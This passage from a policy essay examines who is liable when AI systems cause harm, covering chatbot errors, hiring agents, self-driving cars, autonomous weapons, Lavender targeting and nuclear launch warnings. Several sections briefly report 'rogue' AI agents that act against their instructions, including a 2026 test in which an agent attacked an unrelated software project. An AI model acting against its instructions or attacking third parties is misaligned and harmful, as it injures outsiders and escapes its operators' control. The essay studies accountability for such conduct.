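Air Canada made an argument close to the defence that AB316 forbids. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

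The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent in failing to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt could easily prove the error with a screenshot and the airline's own policy, but a job applicant has no comparable record of the agent's reasons. The decision also does not bind other courts.

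Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is difficult to apply to AI agents that do an employee's job, because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and a machine that owes no legal duties cannot be negligent. The Air Canada tribunal avoided the problem by treating the chatbot as part of the website and focusing on the airline's own carelessness. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, recommends that the US Congress ensure the law holds a responsible human or company liable when a model acts without human oversight.

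### A named company in place of the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act identifies the responsible party before anything goes wrong. A car must be authorised before it can legally drive itself on public roads, and each authorised model must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The company must show that it is reputable, financially sound and able to do the job. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so.

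This is the opposite of what happened in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber. If an authorised car jumps a red light in Manchester, the regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. Not every crash is a breach, because the Act aims for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who sometimes crash too.

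Under an Act of 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured by an insured automated car that was driving itself. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim doesn't have to.

No country's hiring law works like this. One advantage for job applicants would be knowing from the start which company was accountable. The standard would be harder to copy, because most people can recognise careful driving, but two honest recruiters may disagree about who should be a warehouse supervisor.

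Singapore has also tried to settle responsibility in advance, through a voluntary framework for AI agents that its government published in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit what an agent can do, to divide responsibilities among managers, engineers, users and outside suppliers, and to decide when a human must approve an action, such as before an irreversible step. It also asks them to check that this approval still works, given the risk of automation bias. If the logistics company had followed the framework, someone there would have had the job of approving rejections. The applicant could not sue the company for ignoring it, but might cite it as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

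### The party with the duty often lacks the evidence

All these laws depend on someone being able to find out what happened. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is getting clearer about which organisation has a legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence. The agent that rejected the applicant may combine a language model from one company, a database from another, the developer's own scoring rules and a cut-off chosen by the employer. According to Piernot, companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result.

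The logistics company could therefore hand over a complete log that proves only that the system received an application and returned a rejection. If the rejection came in March and the applicant's lawyer writes in November, the company may lawfully have deleted the log in September, and the developer may have replaced the model twice since then. California's employment rules are stricter. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

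The applicant has even less, only a short email. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people in this position. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which had wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI, thought it too weak, because a claimant who has to prove fault needs facts that only the developer has. But the proposal would have covered some claims that the product directive leaves out, and its withdrawal left those claims to national law.

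Discrimination law offers the applicant a partial way round the problem. In the EU, once someone establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a software job without an interview or a reason. She had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but a court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. Courts should not treat an employer more favourably because it is unable, rather than unwilling, to explain its agent's rejections.

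The developer can also produce evidence without understanding the model. It could run the same application through the agent 200 times, then another 200 times with the two-year gap filled by ordinary employment. If the agent rejects 164 of the first group and 58 of the second, the gap clearly matters. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in the Austrian case. The developer needs to have kept the same version of the model and its settings, and the employer can insist on that in the contract of sale, when the developer still wants its business.

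An applicant who proves that the agent was wrong must still prove how much they lost. Perhaps six equally good candidates, including the applicant, were competing for one job. If the job would have paid 30,000 euros more than the applicant earned over the following year, the loss may be closer to 5,000 euros than 30,000, because the applicant had only a one-in-six chance of getting it. Few lawyers would take a case involving two companies and an expert witness for that amount.

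### The dispute over strict liability

Many campaigners want claimants to have to prove less. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill for American states under which developers of the most advanced models would pay for catastrophic harms without victims having to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. According to a one-page summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026), victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, and developers could not use contracts to make other companies pay in their place. The bill would not help the wrongly rejected job applicant, because it covers only catastrophic harms. People who argue about strict liability for AI sometimes have different harms in mind without noticing.

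The case for strict liability is partly about incentives. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason to find and fix risks before release. Negligence also gives companies a financial reason to do this, but only up to the level of care courts demand. Suppose a careful developer earns 800,000 euros a year from a hiring agent whose remaining errors cost applicants 1 million. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it was careful, so it keeps selling a product that does more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would lose 200,000 euros a year and would either improve the agent or withdraw it.

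The argument that strict liability harms innovation is strongest when much of a product's benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose the agent also benefits other applicants by 600,000 euros a year, because they get an answer in a day instead of six weeks. Its total benefit is now 1.4 million euros, against 1 million in harm, but strict liability would still drive it off the market, because the developer pays for all the harm and cannot charge applicants for their benefit. If the 600,000 euros had gone to employers instead, the developer could have raised its price and kept selling the agent. Some medical AI may benefit many people who do not pay for it, but this seems less likely for software that a company buys to cut its recruitment costs.

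Others think existing law handles AI better than its critics suppose. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes the claim that AI's unpredictability defeats the legal requirement of causation, which is one of the main reasons for wanting special rules. Courts have long held people liable for harm whose details they could not predict. But the job applicant's difficulty is mostly in getting evidence, and it would remain even if every legal doctrine worked perfectly.

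What counts as a defect in software is also unclear. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, makes this objection to the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that would apply product liability to AI. The blog also considers the bill biased, because breaking a safety rule would make a product defective, while obeying the rules would only be evidence that it was not. Under the EU's milder directive, a manufacturer that broke a rule can still try to prove that its product was safe. The blog's criticism of the American bill is reasonable, but obeying the rules should not be a complete defence either, because rules about AI go out of date quickly.

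**Insurance.** Supporters of strict liability expect insurers to spread the cost and to demand safety tests before they sell cover. This has worked for cars, where accidents are frequent and mostly unrelated. AI is harder to insure because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 employers, each with a 1% chance a year of a claim for 100,000 euros. If the claims are unrelated, it will pay about 1 million euros in a typical year. If all 1,000 use the same agent and one bad update would make it fail for all of them, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying 100 million. The average payout is the same, but a small insurer could not survive the bad year. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies, so a small firm may wrongly believe it is covered.

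Joint and several liability can leave a small business that deploys AI paying the full award. Suppose a court awards a job applicant 60,000 euros against a café and the developer of its hiring software, and considers the developer 80% responsible. The applicant can collect all 60,000 from the café, which can then claim 48,000 from the developer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the café bears the whole loss. If each party owed only its own share, the applicant would get 12,000 from the café and lose the rest.

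American bills deal with this in several ways. Under the AI LEAD Act, according to the National Law Review, a deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. That protects the café except when the developer is bankrupt, which is when both the café and the applicant most need protection. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would keep joint and several liability but void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto its business customers. Such contracts are a danger to the café, which is too small to negotiate with a leading developer. Requiring developers to carry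 insurance, as most countries do with drivers, would also reduce the risk of the café paying for someone else's mistake.

Some legislators would instead offer developers immunity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick and immunity as a carrot that lawmakers can exchange for audits and disclosures. Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act would protect developers that disclose their training data and evaluation methods. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that the bill is based on the view that unclear liability discourages investment and leaves professionals unsure of their responsibilities. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill from February 2026, would shield developers of advanced models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally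 or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

Disclosure would give claimants evidence they now lack, but the Illinois bill requires too little of developers in exchange for protection from liability. A developer that was merely careless would owe the victims of a catastrophe nothing, as long as it had posted two documents on its website.

Strict liability seems right for developers when AI causes death or serious injury, since they know most about the risks and can insure against them more easily than victims can. For wrongful rejections of job applications, a better remedy is to make the employer and developer prove that the decision was lawful once the applicant has shown good reason to doubt it. This addresses the applicant's lack of evidence without making companies pay every time a recruiter or an AI system picks the wrong person.

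### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals in Congress

The US has no federal law that settles who pays when an AI agent harms a stranger. In October the White House favored lawsuits over new rules to keep AI safe. However, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act against their instructions. If they are right, relying on lawsuits leaves the victims of such agents with very little legal recourse.

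Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

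The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, goes further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the July 2026 test, an agent attacked a software project whose maintainer had no contract with anyone involved. The provision would hold the developer liable for such an attack, although in this test AISI chose the prompts and left the internet connection open. A developer who had to pay for a tester's mistakes would need some way to recover part of the money from the tester.

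The job applicant is also a third party, since they had no contract with the developer. But the employer bought the agent to screen applicants, and a court might not regard a mistaken rejection as an action *against* the applicant in the way that a cyberattack is an action against its victim. The bill also focuses on the most advanced models, and the company that sold the hiring agent may only have built its product on one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, November 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could give applicants more protection. The draft is not law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

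Criminal liability is harder to assign than liability for compensation because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook gives the example of an AI agent that pays people through a gig-work website to carry out parts of a crime. Someone who delivers a package without knowing its contents has no criminal intent, the law does not recognize the agent as having a mind, and the user may have asked for something legal. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would prosecute those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Convicting people who meant no harm is much more serious than making them pay compensation, so strict liability would need narrow limits. A small business owner who knows vaguely that agents can misbehave is less culpable than someone who has switched the safeguards off.

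### Paying without explaining

Suppose the applicant sues, and the logistics company's insurer offers 5,000 euros without admitting fault, on the condition that the applicant keeps the offer confidential. The applicant has rent to pay and accepts. They never learn whether the illness counted against them, nobody at the company has to find out, and the agent goes on rejecting people with gaps in their employment. Liability law has secured compensation for the applicant, but nobody has answered for the decision.

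Strict liability can make this more likely because the company can pay without discussing whether it was at fault. A claimant who has to prove negligence must ask what the company knew and did, and a trial may make the answers public. Payment without that inquiry often suits an injured person with bills to pay, but it doesn't provide what Kiener's lorry driver owed the child's parents.

Conversely, under the GDPR, the applicant might get a full explanation showing that the gap in employment led to the rejection. To get compensation, they would have to bring a separate claim and prove their loss, and by then someone else would have the warehouse supervisor job.

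Under the UK's rules for self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim and inspectors can investigate what went wrong, and neither process has to wait for the other. The inspectors have a duty to reduce future risks but no power to decide who was to blame. An equivalent for hiring would let the applicant take the 5,000 euros and still require the company to find out why its agent rejected them, tell the applicant, and check how many others it had rejected for the same reason.

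## Decisions to kill: autonomous and nuclear weapons

Lethal force is the hardest test of the principle of human responsibility. A mistaken killing cannot be remedied, whereas a rejected job applicant can still get compensation, an explanation and perhaps another job. Speed also matters in war, so an army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that does not.

Armies have had loitering munitions for decades. These drones circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar, then dive on it. Suppose an officer checks an area at noon, finds only military radars far from any houses, and launches one. At two o'clock the enemy parks a mobile radar in a school yard, and the drone dives on it and kills several children. The officer judged the situation at noon carefully, but it had changed by the time the drone struck.

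### What the pope and the Pentagon require

Leo XIV bars machines from lethal decisions in n. 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In n. 199 he sets three criteria for using AI in war: an identifiable chain of responsibility, time for judgement, and the protection of civilians. The attack on the school meets the first, since everyone knows who launched the drone. Whether it meets the second depends on when the judgement has to happen, because the officer had plenty of time at noon but none at two o'clock.

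The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. A weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get new instructions.

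American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the situation, and that such judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. On that reading, the officer's judgement at noon could be enough. The flexibility is useful because defending a ship from missiles and bombing a house call for different kinds of control. But the directive sets no minimum time for judgement, and an army in a hurry will want to cut that time. The definitions are also in dispute, and in July Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them rather than starting again.

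### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of experts agreed on a list of elements for a possible instrument.

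The list describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that this description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this is difficult to apply to a network, where one sensor may spot the target, another component may confirm it and a third may fire, and the components may change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then say in advance exactly what the weapon consists of, which makes it harder to determine beforehand who is responsible for it.

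The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the July draft of this list was good enough to start treaty negotiations. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it spelled out how people should exercise judgement and control. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and it had dropped an earlier rule limiting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted this rule because other targets can change. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would not have saved the school, because a radar is military wherever it stands. To save it, the officer would have needed a shorter flight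 or a way to call the drone back.

Governments weakened the text further in the last days. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, said states "shall refrain from manufacturing" autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully. On 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already have (transcribed in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The December draft had also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September, Turkey's delegate was referring to "control and human judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged that the word "human" apply to both nouns. The wording matters because software can also control a weapon.

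Turkey stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and that states should choose their own forms of control, while Austria said the result fell well below its expectations (both in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). If each state may decide what control means, the text adds little to what the American directive already requires.

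The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia thought existing law sufficient, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome, and on 3 December its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again urged a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

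### Whom command responsibility reaches

Military law already has a way to hold superiors responsible for killings they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a commander is criminally responsible when forces under their effective control commit crimes because the commander failed to control them properly, provided that:

1. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing these crimes or about to, and
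2. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to have them investigated.

If a captain's soldiers have been shooting prisoners for a week, the captain cannot escape by pointing out that nobody ordered it.

The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly. It requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reports that, according to an earlier chair's summary, the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". The doctrine also requires that the commander at least should have known what was coming. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what they will strike. The officer who launched the drone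 had no information about a radar at the school because no radar was there at noon.

Courts can be cautious about holding commanders responsible even when their subordinates are human. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to control troops in another country.

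Prosecutors could instead treat the drone as the officer's weapon and the strike as the officer's own attack, as a gunner is responsible for a shell. This seems a better approach, because the drone is not a soldier. Sending it over a crowded town for six hours might be an unlawful attack regardless of what it hit. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and carelessness is usually not enough, so the officer who checked the area at noon has probably committed no crime. Sparrow concluded from cases like this that armies should not use such weapons.

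The Geneva text offers a less drastic answer. If the law forbids using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, a commander who says "I could not have known what it would hit" comes close to admitting a violation. The commander's duty then applies at launch, when there is time to judge. However, the elements agreed in September are not binding, and breaking such a rule would be a crime only if states made it one.

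Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe reparations even if no individual is guilty. This may do little for the children's families, since they can rarely sue a foreign government and the government can pay without explaining anything. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a line in the March draft stating that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, but added that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapons. A commander who is legally responsible for a strike but could not have influenced it is in the same position as the loan officer with ten seconds per file.

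### The case for letting weapons decide

Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve the response. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 900 metres a second, the missile will arrive in about 28 seconds. If six arrive together, a sailor who had to approve each shot would probably lose the ship. For this reason, navies have long used guns that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves.

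This is a convincing argument for a narrow exception, and the main proposals already contain one. The ICRC's list of objects that are military by nature includes missiles. The American directive waives senior review for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment. Even Leo's ban on lethal decisions hardly applies to shooting down an uncrewed target.

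But a missile-defence system has to distinguish missiles from aircraft with people in them. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The soldiers at the controls had about a minute to decide. Less than two weeks later, Patriots shot down an American navy jet. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Even with an exception for missile defence, somebody must therefore be responsible for how the system tells missiles from aircraft, and for what happens when friendly aircraft fly near it.

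Another argument is that machines could kill fewer civilians than people do. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and will not take revenge for a dead friend. A 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq gives him some support. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them. Russia's delegate made a similar case in Geneva.

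The ICRC replies that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering as well as civilians, and telling whether someone is surrendering takes more than recognising a uniform and a rifle. A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments on cheating, people often refused dishonest instructions that machines carried out. A government that wanted a massacre might likewise use autonomous weapons because they would obey orders that soldiers might refuse.

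Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, so the failures of present machines do not refute it. Testing it would require reliable counts of wrongful killings by soldiers and by machines in similar conditions, and armies seldom publish such figures. If a weapon proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, its opponents could no longer base their case on its mistakes and would have to argue that dignity requires a person to take responsibility for each killing. That argument is harder to make to the civilians who would die if armies used soldiers instead.

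The last argument is that rivals will build these weapons anyway. In a joint appeal in August, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC agreed that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems" was already well under way. They want a treaty for that reason, since a rule that binds everyone removes the fear of being the only one to hold back.

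Earlier weapons bans offer evidence for both supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons before any army had widely used them. In 1997 governments frustrated by the convention's consensus rule agreed a separate, complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they thought they might need mines against an enemy that had never signed it. Members of an autonomous weapons ban would face the same pressure to leave if their enemies had not joined.

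A ban on autonomous weapons would face less opposition if it covered only weapons that target people. Autonomy helps most against missiles, drones and vehicles, and the ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons to target these. But the war in Ukraine suggests that even this narrower ban would deny armies a military advantage. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so an army benefits from drones that can find soldiers without that link.

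### Twenty seconds per target

A system that only recommends whom to kill is not an autonomous weapon under any of these definitions, because a person still decides. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army had used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

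The officers said that the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample by hand and finding it about 90% accurate. After that, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. If one in ten was a mistake, 3,700 of the names were wrong.

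Confirming that the target was a man would also catch few of Lavender's errors. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives, or people who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. The officers also said that commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, a human decision that improving Lavender would not have changed.

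The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions of international law and the military's own rules. Both accounts could be true if the written rules required an independent examination and officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it. The army's records would show how long officers took and how many names they rejected, but outsiders cannot inspect them. If the officers' account is right, the army had a chain of responsibility but met none of Leo's other criteria. Automation bias would then hardly matter, because the officers had no basis for disagreeing with the system.

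### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to set its own limits on military use of the model, which the Pentagon was running on its classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to drop these exceptions. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, but he argued that current models were not reliable enough. He said Anthropic had offered to help improve them.

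The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic did not give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems.

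OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force. The contract language that OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes and bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause covers less than it seems to, because the main policy, Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons after review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safeguards and run its models only in the cloud, which would make them difficult to build into a drone. These limits may restrain the Pentagon more than the clause does.

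The Pentagon had a fair point that the government, rather than a supplier, should make these decisions. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and an army can't stop to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle. Still, a developer that believes its model is too unreliable to choose whom to kill has a duty not to sell it for that purpose, just as an aircraft maker should not sell a plane it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have respected both points by buying from another company.

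Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation made under another law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court addressed whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill.

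### Nuclear launch

Governments come closest to agreement about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Nobel laureates and others met at the Vatican and adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, so that human control remains meaningful.

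A rule that a human must make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons is easy to satisfy. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. Once officers have detected and assessed the launch and reached the president, only a few minutes may be left. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". If an AI system reports an attack with 98% confidence and a president orders a launch four minutes later, a human has made the final decision, but with no chance to find out whether the warning is true.

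The 98% could also mislead. Imagine a warning system that detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a false alarm is ten times as likely as an attack, and the probability that a given warning is real is

1/(1 + 10) ≈ 9%.

Even if engineers cut false alarms to one every 2,700 years, a warning would be only 50% likely to be real. But if a severe crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, a warning from the first system is about 99% likely to be real, assuming that the crisis does not also cause more false alarms. The president's judgement about the political situation therefore matters a great deal, and that judgement takes time.

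A second, independent source helps more than a slightly better first one. Suppose ground radar also detects every attack and confirms only one in a hundred false alarms. On an ordinary day, its confirmation raises the probability of an attack from 9% to about 91%, and if it detects nothing, there is no attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed nothing and partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

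Petrov could do this because he saw the sources separately and had knowledge of war that the computer lacked. An AI system that merges satellite and radar data into one confidence score would hide the disagreement that made him doubt. If the same software interprets both sources, one fault could also make them falsely agree. The 2022 pledge is better than a rule that covers only the final decision because it also covers the steps that inform a leader. To keep it, governments would have to show leaders the evidence from each source separately and have it examined by people who can say that the machine is wrong.

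AI could also give leaders more time, for example by recognising a harmless rocket launch sooner or by finding a fault in a sensor. Commanders may use the extra minutes to check the warning, or they may come to expect an answer sooner, which would cancel the gain.

In a separate passage on disarmament, the laureates' declaration calls on nuclear states to lengthen decision time and move away from launch-on-warning, the practice of firing before the enemy's missiles land. Defenders of this practice argue that a country that waits may lose its land-based missiles. But a country with missiles on submarines at sea could still retaliate after that loss, and waiting gives it a chance to find out that the alarm was false. That chance matters greatly because nobody can recall a missile after launch. Countries without such submarines have less reason to feel safe waiting and would first need some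 other protection for their missiles.
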